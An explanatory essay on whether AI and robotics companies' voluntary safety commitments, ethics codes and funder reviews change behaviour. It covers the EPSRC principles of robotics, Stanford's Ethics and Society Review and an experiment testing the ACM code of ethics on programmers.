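# AI and robotics companies on safe deployment, and whether self-regulation and ethics codes change what they do

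## What companies and research funders say about safety, and what self-regulation means

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) and robots make many public promises about safety. They adopt codes of ethics, sign joint pledges, follow technical standards that their own engineers helped write, and publish policies on how they test new products. In most cases, no law requires them to do so. Self-regulation means that companies or professions write and apply their own rules, with or without outside checks. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law requires and no court would ordinarily enforce.

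Whether such promises change anything is a question as old as the craft guilds that policed their own members' work. The question is more pressing for AI because many of the products are autonomous systems, machines or programs that act for some time without a person directing each step, such as driverless cars. In addition, a handful of companies make the most capable AI models at any given time, known as frontier models, and know far more about them than any government does. Public research funders also pay for some of the work and make similar statements about it.

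### Benefits first, then safety

Public statements about AI tend to begin with its benefits and turn to safety later. In June, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, published a policy agenda that opens with its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most kinds of work) "benefits all of humanity". The agenda then sets out five principles and acknowledges under the fourth that AI will bring new risks. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) argues for putting benefits first on the grounds that "the greatest risk of all would be missing out" on what AI can do for people, which implies that delay is itself a harm.

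When OpenAI discusses hazards, it talks about safety and seldom about ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) searched 424 articles on the company's website, dating from 2015 to July 2025, and found some form of the word "ethics" in 16 of them (3.8%), 11 of which used it once. In 2024 alone, forms of "safe" appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Word counts don't show how a company behaves, and a company might do careful ethical work under the name of safety. But the choice of word narrows the subject, because safety suggests faults and misuse, which engineers can test for, while ethics would also include who loses work and who gets to decide.

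Public funders present their aims in much the same order, with economic growth before safety. In its February 2026 strategy, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's public research funder, directs over £1.6 billion to the AI sector, ties the money to economic growth, and then accepts "a duty to ensure that AI is deployed safely and effectively". Safety matters here partly because people will not adopt technology they do not trust. One outcome UKRI wants by 2031 is that "policy, regulation and public trust are adapted to an AI-enabled world". This wording is odd, because trust ought to depend on whether the systems are trustworthy. The strategy does include money for research on testing and assurance, which could help people judge that.

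Robot makers talk about safety more like manufacturers do, as part of a product's quality. Agility Robotics sells a humanoid warehouse robot called Digit. Its co-founder and chairman told a US Senate subcommittee in March that safety "often lags behind technical ability" and that the industry owes the public "a solid safety argument backed by data" (Shelton, 2026). Agility's approach is to start in controlled workplaces and develop safety standards there with other makers.

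That argument works only if buyers pay for quality. Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot dominated the research market from 2020 to 2022. Fiorillo (2026), the company's chief legal officer, told a House subcommittee that cheaper, less reliable and less safe Chinese robots have since flooded that market because researchers found them "good enough". Fiorillo was describing competitors, so the claim about their safety needs some caution. If it is right, the robots' lower safety did not stop researchers from buying them.

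Fiorillo's remedy was government support for the whole American robotics industry, and the other recurring theme in these statements is the cost of falling behind China. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that any policy slowing American model releases "even by a month" could endanger American leadership (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the same national-security language throughout the major AI companies' submissions to the US government's AI Action Plan. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five developers' proposals and finds that they disagree about what governments should do. The race argument is hard to reconcile with any promise of caution, because if a month's delay is dangerous, so is a promise to spend an extra month on testing, and a company under pressure has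 a respectable reason to drop that promise.

### From ethics codes to self-regulatory organisations

Gavoor (2026), in *Governing AI Without Agencies*, describes self-regulation as ranging from voluntary codes to organisations with enforceable rulebooks, audits and sanctions.

An ethics code, a written list of principles meant to guide the decisions of a profession's members or a company's staff, is among the loosest forms of self-regulation. An engineer following a principle such as "avoid harm" still has to decide how much testing is enough.

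In a joint pledge, several companies publicly make the same promise. In 2022, for example, six robot makers pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots, in a letter that Axios printed in full in *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots*. Signatories can monitor one another, though usually nobody is assigned to do so.

A consensus standard is a technical specification that committees of industry and other experts agree on through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It is more exact than a pledge, so an engineer can measure a machine against it and a customer can write it into a contract. Mueller and Yoo (2026) argue for governing AI mainly through such standards, an approach they call "second-best" because ideal governance is unattainable.

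A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its frontier models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make chemical or biological weapons, and the company must strengthen its safeguards when a model crosses one. It is debatable whether a framework is stricter than a standard, because a framework ties particular findings to particular actions, but the company that writes it can change it alone.

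The strictest form of self-regulation is the self-regulatory organisation, which an industry funds and which writes and enforces rules for its members, sometimes under a government agency. The usual American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains that every brokerage firm has to join FINRA, which writes the rules subject to approval by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that a firm that breaks them risks a fine, a suspension or a permanent bar. Most leading AI developers already belong to a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but it has no statutory authority and cannot make anyone join.

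Some writers would not call that last form self-regulation. *Beyond Training* (2026) uses the term only for schemes that rely on reputation, contracts and pressure between companies, with no independent certifier. One advantage of the wider usage is that it leaves open how much difference an outside check makes.

### Why industry wants to write the rules

The main argument for self-regulation is that the people who understand a frontier model best work for the company that trained it. Thomas points out that much of what a regulator would need to know is a trade secret or known only to insiders, and that government salaries make it hard to hire anyone who could interpret it. Eric Schmidt, a former chairman of Google, said that there is "no one in government who can get it right". Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes this remark and disputes it. Google suggests that an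 industry-funded regulator could pay market rates. These are good reasons to get information and staff from the industry, but weaker reasons to let it decide how much risk the public should bear.

Self-regulatory bodies can also change rules faster than legislatures can. In Thomas's example, rules written for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, would have needed substantial revision for its successor, GPT-4. FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect the day it is published, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it.

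A company acting alone has even more flexibility. Anthropic issued eight versions of its policy between September 2023 and May 2026, including four in about the last hundred days of that period. Some of the changes were useful, such as one that clarified the definition of a threshold after readers pointed out that the wording was ambiguous.

AI models and robots cross borders easily, but most national laws apply only within one country. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) complains that a patchwork of national rules raises costs, especially for small firms. It counts industry self-regulation as one of four pillars of global AI governance, but regulation is another, so the ICC is not asking for private rules alone. The complaint about patchworks also leaves open who should write the rules. Fiorillo made a similar complaint about differing state laws and asked Congress for a single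 national framework.

### Why critics distrust the promises

A company that sets its own safety rules also profits from the product those rules might delay. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the voluntary commitments of frontier developers as "failing" on four of six governance dimensions and "strained" on the other two. The companies define the risks, choose the tests, report on themselves and revise their promises unilaterally.

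In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and disclosed, among other lapses, that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That reason may well be sound, and a company trying to deceive people would be unlikely to publish a three-day lapse. But the episode shows the difficulty with self-regulation, because the same company wrote the rule, found the breach, judged the risk to be minimal and relaxed the rule.

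Vague wording makes it hard to check whether an organisation has kept its commitments. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) welcomes ethical principles for AI but objects that they bind nobody and are often too abstract to give detailed guidance. UKRI, for instance, says it will support the projects it funds in developing AI responsibly, with tools and training "mandated where appropriate", but it is hard to imagine what would breach that commitment.

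Other critics worry less about the company that makes a promise than about competitors that free ride, benefiting from an industry scheme's good name without the expense of following it. One AI company's conduct also affects the reputation of the others. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, so most of the losses from a firm's cutting corners fall on its competitors. Meanwhile, a careful firm releases its models later and loses customers and perhaps investors.

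Ethics washing is the charge that an organisation publishes ethical principles to look responsible or avoid regulation, without changing what it does. Critics modelled the term on greenwashing, the same charge about environmental claims. According to *Digital ethicswashing* (Schultz, Conti and Seele, 2024), the complaint has been prominent since 2019, when Thomas Metzinger, a member of the European Union's panel on ethical guidelines for AI, used the term to harshly criticise that effort. Schultz and colleagues also mention an opposite danger, "ethics bashing", in which people come to dismiss AI ethics as trivial.

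Critics of self-regulation question both companies' motives and their conduct. Outsiders can sometimes establish the conduct, but rarely the motive. Defenders of self-regulation freely admit that companies want to avoid new laws. City Journal quotes Gavoor's remark that companies take up voluntary governance "in part to stave off federal or state intervention". This motive is weaker evidence against self-regulation than it seems, because a company that fears a new law may behave well to avoid one. But the company loses that incentive when it no longer expects a law.

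### When a company has reason to keep its word

Most of these arguments are about incentives, and a simple inequality brings them together. A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when

C < p × F + R

Here C is the cost of keeping the promise, p is the chance that someone catches a breach, F is the resulting penalty, and R is the reputational gain from keeping the promise. The penalty can be a fine, lost customers or a new law.

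Take a developer that has promised six weeks of safety testing before each release (the figures are invented). The delay costs it $40 million in sales. Outsiders would notice a skipped test one time in ten, and exposure would cost $100 million, so the expected penalty is $10 million. A name for caution brings in another $15 million. The promise costs $40 million to keep and returns $25 million, and the developer skips the tests. Other circumstances give other answers:

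| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Expected penalty for a breach | Reputational gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports on itself | $40m | 10% × $100m = $10m | $15m | Breaks it |
| An auditor catches half of all breaches | $40m | 50% × $100m = $50m | $15m | Keeps it |
| The same auditor, but a rival is about to release | $80m | 50% × $100m = $50m | $15m | Breaks it |
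| No auditor, but all rivals have to wait too | $20m | 10% × $100m = $10m | $15m | Keeps it |

An independent audit, in which a body the company does not control checks its conduct against stated criteria, raises p. Competition raises C and can cancel the effect of the audit. The last row is essentially Thomas's case for compulsory membership of a self-regulatory organisation, because if every developer must run the tests, none of them falls far behind by doing so. Free riding affects R, because R includes only the goodwill that a company would lose by breaking its promise. If customers trust every company in the industry equally, R is zero, and in the last row that alone is enough for the company to break its promise.

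The inequality is crude. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, which limits the penalty F, so after a catastrophe F could be far smaller than the harm. People also sometimes keep promises because they made them, regardless of what they stand to gain or lose.

Even so, it suggests asking of any such promise what exactly the company promised, who checks, what the company gives up by keeping the promise, and what happens if the company breaks it. The wording comes first because if no conduct would clearly count as a breach, p is close to zero and the size of the penalty hardly matters. Secrecy has a similar effect. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave 16 companies an average score of 52%, but they could judge only what the companies had disclosed, so a low score might mean that a company broke a promise or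 that it kept one without disclosing it.

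## A research funder's principles of robotics

An early set of written principles for robot makers came from two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), both now part of UKRI. In September 2010 they invited people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences to a retreat on robotics. The group wrote five principles for designers, builders and users of robots and seven messages for researchers. The EPSRC published the document online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017) republished it in a journal as *Principles of robotics*.

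The group wrote principles although nobody had asked for them. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who took part, recalls that the councils seemed to want only a discussion, but the academics wanted something to show for their time. The councils feared that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food, and told the group that this would severely threaten the economy. They also hoped to draw media attention away from people promoting fear of robots. The exercise therefore began partly as an effort to manage the reputation of robotics. But Bryson adds that the participants themselves raised the points about responsibility and deception, knowing that these would anger some of their colleagues.

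### What the five principles ask

The group started from the novelist Isaac Asimov's three laws for his fictional robots, which must not harm people, must obey them and must protect themselves. Boden and colleagues rejected these laws for two reasons. The laws don't work in practice, because no robot can know all the ways a person might come to harm. They also treat the robot as if it were a person, when laws should bind the people who design and use robots.

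Under the first principle, nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". The group compared robots to knives and guns, which have peaceful uses and which most societies control but don't ban. An inventive user could use almost any robot for violence, so the principle covers only the designer's intent. The group accepted that robot makers would lose some sales because of it.

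The national security exception troubled even its drafters. Most of those present had pacifist leanings, according to Bryson, but armies already used robots as weapons, and the group concluded that opening with a rule everyone knew to be false would weaken the whole document. The drafters hoped that, with the exception included, engineers working on military robots would accept the other principles instead of dismissing all five. Alan Winfield, one of the drafters, announced the principles in a 2011 blog post, *Revisiting Asimov*. A reader objected there that "national security" could mean anything and would therefore permit any military robot. Winfield replied that the phrase was "a pragmatic compromise" and the part of the document he liked least.

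The exception for national security leaves a rule against lethal robots in civilian life. Even that rule is not entirely clear, because the document does not define national security. A government could try to stretch the term to cover an armed police robot used against terrorists.

Under the second principle, "humans, not robots, are responsible agents". On this view a robot is a tool, and if it breaks the law, one or more people are to blame, even if it has learned behaviour its designer did not foresee. The worry, Bryson explains, is that people readily treat robots as if they were alive, and a company or government could exploit this confusion by blaming the robot. Designers should also make robots comply with existing law, including privacy law, "as far as is practicable". The drafters' example was a care robot that records a vulnerable patient day and night and sends the data to a hospital.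 The designer has to weigh the possible medical benefit against the patient's rights to privacy and to refuse treatment.

The third principle treats robots as products, which manufacturers should make safe and secure, as they do toys and household appliances. The drafters wanted the industry to adopt public standards and tests as soon as possible, partly so that companies would know exactly what they had to do. They also deleted a phrase that would have let owners or manufacturers equip a robot for "self-defence", such as with a built-in taser to deter thieves. They noted that this went further than existing law.

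The fourth principle, the hardest to word, was that designers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be transparent". The group did not object to robot toys comforting people who are unable to keep a pet, but worried that once someone had grown attached to such a toy, its manufacturer might claim that it had needs and charge for meeting them. The drafters considered whether every robot should carry a bar code, or whether owners should be able to look up its functions in a register, but did not settle on either.

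The fifth principle is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car but has no such register for dogs or cats, and the drafters thought robots should be treated like cars. Someone injured by a robot would then know whom to approach first, even if the designer and the user turned out to share the blame. By 2016, as Bryson points out, drones had created the problem the drafters foresaw, and some countries had begun to require licences for them.

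The seven messages are mostly about public trust. The second, "Bad practice hurts us all", is about the problem of shared reputation. The drafters illustrated it with scientists working on genetically modified crops, whose statements to the press no longer carried any weight. The most definite commitment in the document is in the seventh message, under which researchers who see an erroneous account in the press "commit to take the time to contact the reporting journalists". An outsider could check whether they had done so much more easily than whether a designer had properly weighed a patient's privacy.

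### Objections and replies

In April 2016 Britain's main learned society for AI research held a workshop in Sheffield to review the principles. In *Ethical principles of robotics*, Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report that the workshop attracted 14 commentaries and that participants voted on 14 amendments, additions or reflections. They write that nine passed, although their breakdown of the votes shows clear majorities for only seven. Participants agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through "a thorough and inclusive process". The journal version published the following year left the text unchanged.

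In his commentary *Legal vs. ethical obligations* (2017), the philosopher Vincent Müller complained that the principles mix duties the law already imposes with ethical demands that go beyond it. Someone who reads that robots should be safe might think safety is optional, but a company that sells an unsafe product is already breaking the law. The phrase "as far as is practicable" makes this worse, because impracticality doesn't normally excuse breaking the law. The first principle, with its exception, roughly restates European weapons law, under which states hold the weapons of war and private citizens can get licences for some small firearms.

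If Müller is right, a law-abiding manufacturer could keep several of these promises without doing anything new. Bryson in effect replies, in a paper for the same workshop, that the principles were meant overall to make clear that responsibility for a robot is no different from responsibility for anything else made and sold in Britain, so existing law should be adequate. That is a reasonable aim for a public statement, particularly if some companies hoped to argue that robots were a special case. But it leaves only a few ways the principles could have changed what manufacturers did, chiefly the rule against arming robots to protect themselves, the demand for transparency and the proposed register.

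The demand for transparency drew a different objection. In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), the Sheffield psychologist Tony Prescott argued that people may grow attached to a robot however obviously mechanical it is. In a well-known experiment from 1944, viewers of a simple animation described moving geometric shapes as if they were living beings, mostly people. Owners of Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, felt a strong urge to look after a crude picture on a small screen. If so, telling users that a robot is a machine may do little to protect them. Prescott also thought it rash to assume that robots would always be mere tools, because a future robot might be able to suffer without its makers noticing. (Prescott disclosed being a director of a company that develops companion robots.)

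Other roboticists had complained that some robots need to deceive people to do their job, such as making lonely people feel less alone. Bryson answered that experiments should decide whether they do. People become deeply involved with fictional characters they know aren't real, so a robot can probably give comfort without deceiving anyone. Bryson also thinks nobody should manufacture robots that might one day deserve moral consideration, because robots are property and owning persons is wrong.

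The two sides are closer than they seem, since both believe that people can form attachments to things they know are not alive. A manufacturer can exploit such an attachment without lying. The fourth principle forbids deceptive design that exploits the vulnerable, so it would not cover a company that openly described its product as a machine and then charged a lonely customer heavily to keep it running.

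### From a web page to a British standard

Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, judged that the EPSRC's 2010 effort had "failed to create an enduring set of principles". That seems too harsh, because the British Standards Institution had by then published BS 8611, a 2016 guide to the ethical design and application of robots that, according to Boden and colleagues, incorporates the principles. Bryson notes that it lists deception, intended or not, and anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in machines, as hazards. Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics*, a commentary by one of the drafters, describes BS 8611 as a comprehensive set of ethical risks with guidance on reducing them. An engineer can work through a list of hazards more easily than a principle. However, BS 8611 is a guide, and manufacturers are free to ignore it.

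An influential 2015 paper on research priorities for AI also cited the principles, and Winfield described them to a parliamentary inquiry in *Written evidence submitted by Professor Alan Winfield*. Bryson has claimed that the AI principles the G20 countries endorsed in 2019 are essentially the same five with some improvements. The resemblance is loose and would not by itself show influence. Most of this evidence comes from people who helped write the principles, and it concerns influence on other documents. Neither Boden and colleagues nor Bryson identifies a robot whose design changed because of the principles.

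Grant holders have apparently never had to follow the principles. Boden and colleagues wrote that the five rules were "not intended as hard-and-fast laws" and were meant to inform debate. The document sets no conditions for receiving a grant, assigns nobody to check compliance and provides no penalty. Five years after its publication, Bryson wanted the principles turned into firmer policy or even law but had "yet to discover the process" for doing so. The lack of enforcement is odd because the EPSRC decides who gets research grants, which gives it more hold over the people it addresses than most bodies that publish ethical principles have.

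### What funders ask of applicants

The EPSRC now uses some of that power through what it calls responsible innovation. Under its AREA framework, researchers should anticipate the effects of their work, reflect on its purposes, engage with other people and act on what they learn. UKRI's *Responsible innovation* page presents the framework as what the EPSRC expects from researchers. The expectation is flexible. In *Research integrity in healthcare technologies*, the EPSRC tells applicants that there is no overarching checklist, that detailed consideration may sometimes be "premature or even unwarranted", and that in other areas responsible innovation may be highly recommended or even required.

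The University of Reading's *Ethics and Responsible Research* guidance warns staff that assessors will score UKRI applications on ethics and on their approach to responsible research. Doctoral students in the EPSRC's training centres must take a course in responsible innovation, according to the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation* page. Imperial College London's *Responsible Research Innovation* page says that applicants for money to put research to practical use will now have to consider the subject too. A poor score could lose someone a grant in a close competition, so these requirements have more force than a published principle. However, assessors score a statement of intentions, which the applicant writes before the work begins and while trying to make the project look attractive.

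In an earlier experiment, the EPSRC asked nanoscience researchers to submit a register of risks with their grant applications, and most concentrated on relatively minor ones such as laboratory safety. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), which describes the experiment, argues that funders give applicants little incentive to discuss harm because the criteria for grants focus on public benefit. Evidence on the AREA framework itself is limited. *The EPSRC's responsible innovation framework*, a pilot project that surveyed and interviewed EPSRC-funded researchers and PhD students, starts by noting that hardly anyone had investigated whether training in responsible innovation changes design practices.

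The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has a similar problem. It judges proposals on intellectual merit and "broader impacts", and applicants use the second criterion to describe how their work could benefit society. In 2024 the NSF asked for public comment on research ethics under the CHIPS and Science Act. Scholars at Stanford University replied that it should also ask how a project might do harm, and should recruit reviewers able to judge the answer (Stanford HAI, 2024). They thought the change would be fairly easy, since applicants already have to write about impacts.

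The European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, which ran until 2020, relied less on what applicants chose to disclose. Applicants completed a checklist of ethical issues, but every proposal in line for funding then went through an ethics review, even if the applicant had ticked no boxes. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals* describes the process in two of the programme's schemes. In one, the funder's own staff could look first at proposals that raised no immediate concern. Full screening required at least two outside experts, and serious or complex cases could go on to a deeper assessment.

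### Stanford's review before the money arrives

American universities review research on people through institutional review boards. Under federal rules, however, those boards should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge that a study produces. A project to build a surveillance algorithm from existing data may therefore need no ethical review. Stanford created its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020 to fill that gap. The university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) does not release a grant until the review is complete, which gives the ESR a power over researchers that the 2010 principles never had.

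Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the process. Applicants write a short statement of the risks their project poses to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how they will design the research to address them. The institute chooses the proposals it would like to fund, and at least two members of a faculty panel then read each one. The panel can approve a proposal, ask for changes or, as a last resort, recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision. Early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring applicants to say how they would reduce each risk.

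In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It asked the researchers on all 6 large projects and 10 of the seed projects to respond to its concerns. One of the large projects proposed AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers, and whether software designed to keep students enrolled would learn to neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it on diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity. Another team wanted to build a way to detect stress at work, a tool that an oppressive employer could abuse. After discussions with the panel, the team promised to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project.

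To find out whether the review had any effect, Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard from 23 projects. They also had people outside the panel and the funding programme interview 16 researchers. In the survey, 58% of respondents felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, as did 67% of those the panel had asked to respond. The 58% figure is imprecise because so few people answered. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page gives it a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

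The interviews were less favourable. Only 4 of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change they had made, though one of them had refocused the main research question on privacy. Six more said it was too early to point to a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five believed it had not changed their design, and the last had already collected the data that concerned the panel.

These are the researchers' own reports, and people who have just received a grant may speak well of the process that came with it. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure attitudes or behaviour before the review, and that a few applicants chose this grant programme because of the review. There was no comparison group, so some of the projects might have changed anyway. Independent readers could test the effect better by comparing the plans of researchers who went through the review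 with those of similar researchers who did not, ideally with the two groups chosen by lottery.

Some of the evidence is independent of anyone's opinion of the review. In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, the panel identified ethical issues that the researchers had not mentioned, and the tutoring team made its commitments in answer to specific questions. Stanford HAI describes a later project to predict how toxic new chemicals would be. Examples in the statement form helped the researchers realise that someone could use their tool to develop poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards, and they consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back for more help. This prompted the ESR to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

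The survey also shows why the review had to be compulsory. Everyone who answered was willing to go through it again, but 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required. A voluntary scheme would probably have lost them. The review took little work. The statement was about a page long, and one engineer described spending two hours with colleagues thinking of bad ways to use their technology, so as not to be embarrassed in front of the panel. That is easy to do when the alternative is losing a grant. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals in the first year, so the threat of losing a grant was not tested. That might mean that the panel's coaching worked or that it was reluctant to refuse colleagues.

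By November 2024 the scheme had covered more than 160 proposals, worth over $67 million. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* call, with a deadline in August 2026, offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each. It still required a one-page statement and listed the panel's recommendations among the selection criteria.

The review has less influence on researchers after they are funded. Bernstein and colleagues planned to recheck each project's statement every year, alongside its annual report to the funder. The 2026 call requires a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but not on the commitments researchers made to the panel.

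## The ACM code of ethics, tested on programmers

Most programmers never face a panel that can withhold their funding, as Stanford's reviewers could, so a professional code of ethics has to influence them mainly through their own judgement. The best-known code in computing belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, which adopted its first in 1972. In 2018 the ACM revised the code for the first time since 1992. Researchers at North Carolina State University tested whether reading it changed what programmers said they would do, and found no effect.

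### What the code requires

ACM's (2018) booklet on the code sets out general principles, professional responsibilities and extra duties for leaders, and makes the public good "always the primary consideration". Many of the principles, such as avoiding harm and being honest, are as broad as the EPSRC's, but some of the guidance is more specific. Programmers should collect only the minimum personal information they need. They have to report signs that a system might cause harm, and may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing. Machine learning calls for "extraordinary care", and if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers must reassess it frequently "or it should not be deployed". This rule would be demanding if companies applied it strictly to large AI models, whose behaviour even their developers struggle to predict.

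While ACM was revising the code, many people asked it to define terms such as "harm" and "public good", and some wanted specific rules for AI. The drafters refused both requests. They wrote in Communications of the ACM that social values change, that a competent professional should be able to interpret such terms, and that supporting materials are easier to keep up to date than the code itself. This is a fair defence of general principles, and the booklet includes worked cases, but the broad wording still makes a breach hard to prove.

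### What happens to a member who breaks it

The principles are meant for everyone who works in computing, but ACM can punish only its members, of whom it had nearly 100,000 in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Capturing the conscience of the computing profession*. Under the procedures in place in August 2022, a complaint normally had to arrive within 180 days of the alleged breach. The chair of the ethics committee could dismiss it, offer the member a way to put things right or open an inquiry. Penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and included bans on attending conferences or publishing in ACM journals. If a contested case reached ACM's full governing council, three-quarters of all council members had to agree on a penalty.

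A publishing ban could badly damage an academic's career but might barely affect a programmer at a company, and nobody needs to belong to ACM to write software. ACM could also decline a complaint if another organisation had a greater interest in the matter, or if a lawsuit or government investigation already covered it. Many serious disputes about a company's product would probably meet one of those conditions.

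Few people complain under the code. In early 2023 *Communications of the ACM* reported 5 to 10 complaints a year, or at most about one for every 10,000 members. Of these, 2 to 5 were within the rules and had enough evidence to investigate. Over the same period, ACM received roughly 100 complaints a year about its publications. ACM's *Ethics and Plagiarism Update* reports 82 publication complaints in the 2025 financial year, 62 of them about authorship, including plagiarism. ACM evidently can police conduct in its own journals and conferences, but it has much less influence in the workplaces where people build software.

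ACM also keeps its proceedings on complaints under the code as confidential as it reasonably can, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the complaints concerned harmful software. A committee set up in 2021 proposed sharing more about serious violations, in some cases with the offender's employer. That would have made the penalties matter more to programmers outside universities, but a law firm advised ACM that the risk of a defamation suit was "significant".

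### The experiment

Because penalties are so remote, the code is most likely to change behaviour by persuading programmers who read it. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it does. They first interviewed software engineering researchers about ethical decisions they had faced, but concluded that people might not remember such decisions or might not want to discuss them face to face. So they wrote 21 short scenarios based on 82 posts about ethics from an online forum for software engineers and on an earlier study of business students. They tried the scenarios on nine graduate students and kept 11, favouring those on which the students disagreed, because people can settle easy cases without a code.

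The participants were 63 undergraduates and 105 American software developers with at least five years' experience. The students received extra credit on a course project, and a survey company recruited the developers. All imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the rest that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. For each scenario, everyone chose between two actions or answered "unsure".

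One scenario resembled the dispute between the driverless car company Waymo and its rival Uber, which began after a Waymo engineer took the company's source code home. Participants could download data to a personal hard drive and keep working at home, or stay longer at the office. Of the 29 students who had seen the code of ethics, 27 chose to stay at the office, as did 32 of the 34 who had not. Among the professionals, 84% of each group stayed. The code of ethics could hardly have improved the students' answers, since almost all of them chose the more careful option without it.

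Other scenarios divided people more evenly. The table shows four of the eleven, with percentages calculated from the published counts. For two of these, the article identifies the answers only by letter, so the percentages show whether the groups differed but not which group behaved better.

| Scenario | Answer counted | Students with code | Students without | Professionals with code | Professionals without |
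|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking data home (Waymo) | Stay at the office | 93% | 94% | 84% | 84% |
| Software that cheats an emissions test | Build it | 17% | 21% | 43% | 38% |
| Collecting user data | Answer B | 52% | 35% | 59% | 46% |
| Intellectual property | Answer A | 45% | 47% | 71% | 50% |

McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or for professionals. The researchers made 22 comparisons, and on average about one in 20 will look significant by chance alone, so they set a stricter threshold. Even the gap of 21 percentage points among professionals in the last row did not meet it. Students showed almost no gap on the same question, which is another reason to treat the professionals' gap as chance.

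### What the null result can show

The university's press release had the headline *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, which claims more than the experiment established. Participants who did not see the code had still read that their company cared about ethics, so the experiment compared the code with a one-line reminder. Several pages of principles had no detectable benefit beyond that reminder. Participants might have answered differently if the company had said nothing about ethics.

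The experiment was also too small to reliably detect modest effects. On a question that divides the professionals evenly, an experiment of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points. For the students, the difference would have to be about 35 points to have the same chance of detection, and the stricter threshold raises both figures. A code that changed one decision in ten would be well worth having, but this experiment would probably not have detected an effect of that size.

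The participants also read the code once, just before answering, and had no colleagues to discuss it with. They may not have read it closely. The researchers tracked how the students used the web page and found that leaving out the two who had barely looked at it made no difference, but they did not track the professionals, for privacy reasons. No one faced a real deadline or manager. Participants had only two options, while a programmer at work would have more, and the obvious response to a bad instruction is often to propose something else.

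The risk that people described themselves as more ethical than they are is smaller here than one might expect, since 42 of the 105 professionals apparently said they would build software that cheats an emissions test. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a company can give a new employee the code and expect very different decisions. Most developers do not get even that much exposure to it. Only 39 of the professionals knew beforehand that ACM had a code of ethics, although 100 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation.

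### People who knew the Volkswagen story

The emissions scenario came from the scandal over Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected when regulators were testing a car and cut its pollution only then. Volkswagen engineers had raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, which the ACM code says may be necessary when leaders fail to act. By 2017 the scandal had cost the company $30 billion.

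After the scenarios, the researchers asked participants whether they had recognised any news stories. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal had been willing to build the software, compared with 12 of the other 44. (The article does not label the two answers, but the 12 must be the students willing to cheat, because 47 students gave the other answer and only 44 had not mentioned the story.) The difference was statistically significant, and McNamara and colleagues suggest that programmers might learn more from infamous cases than from principles.

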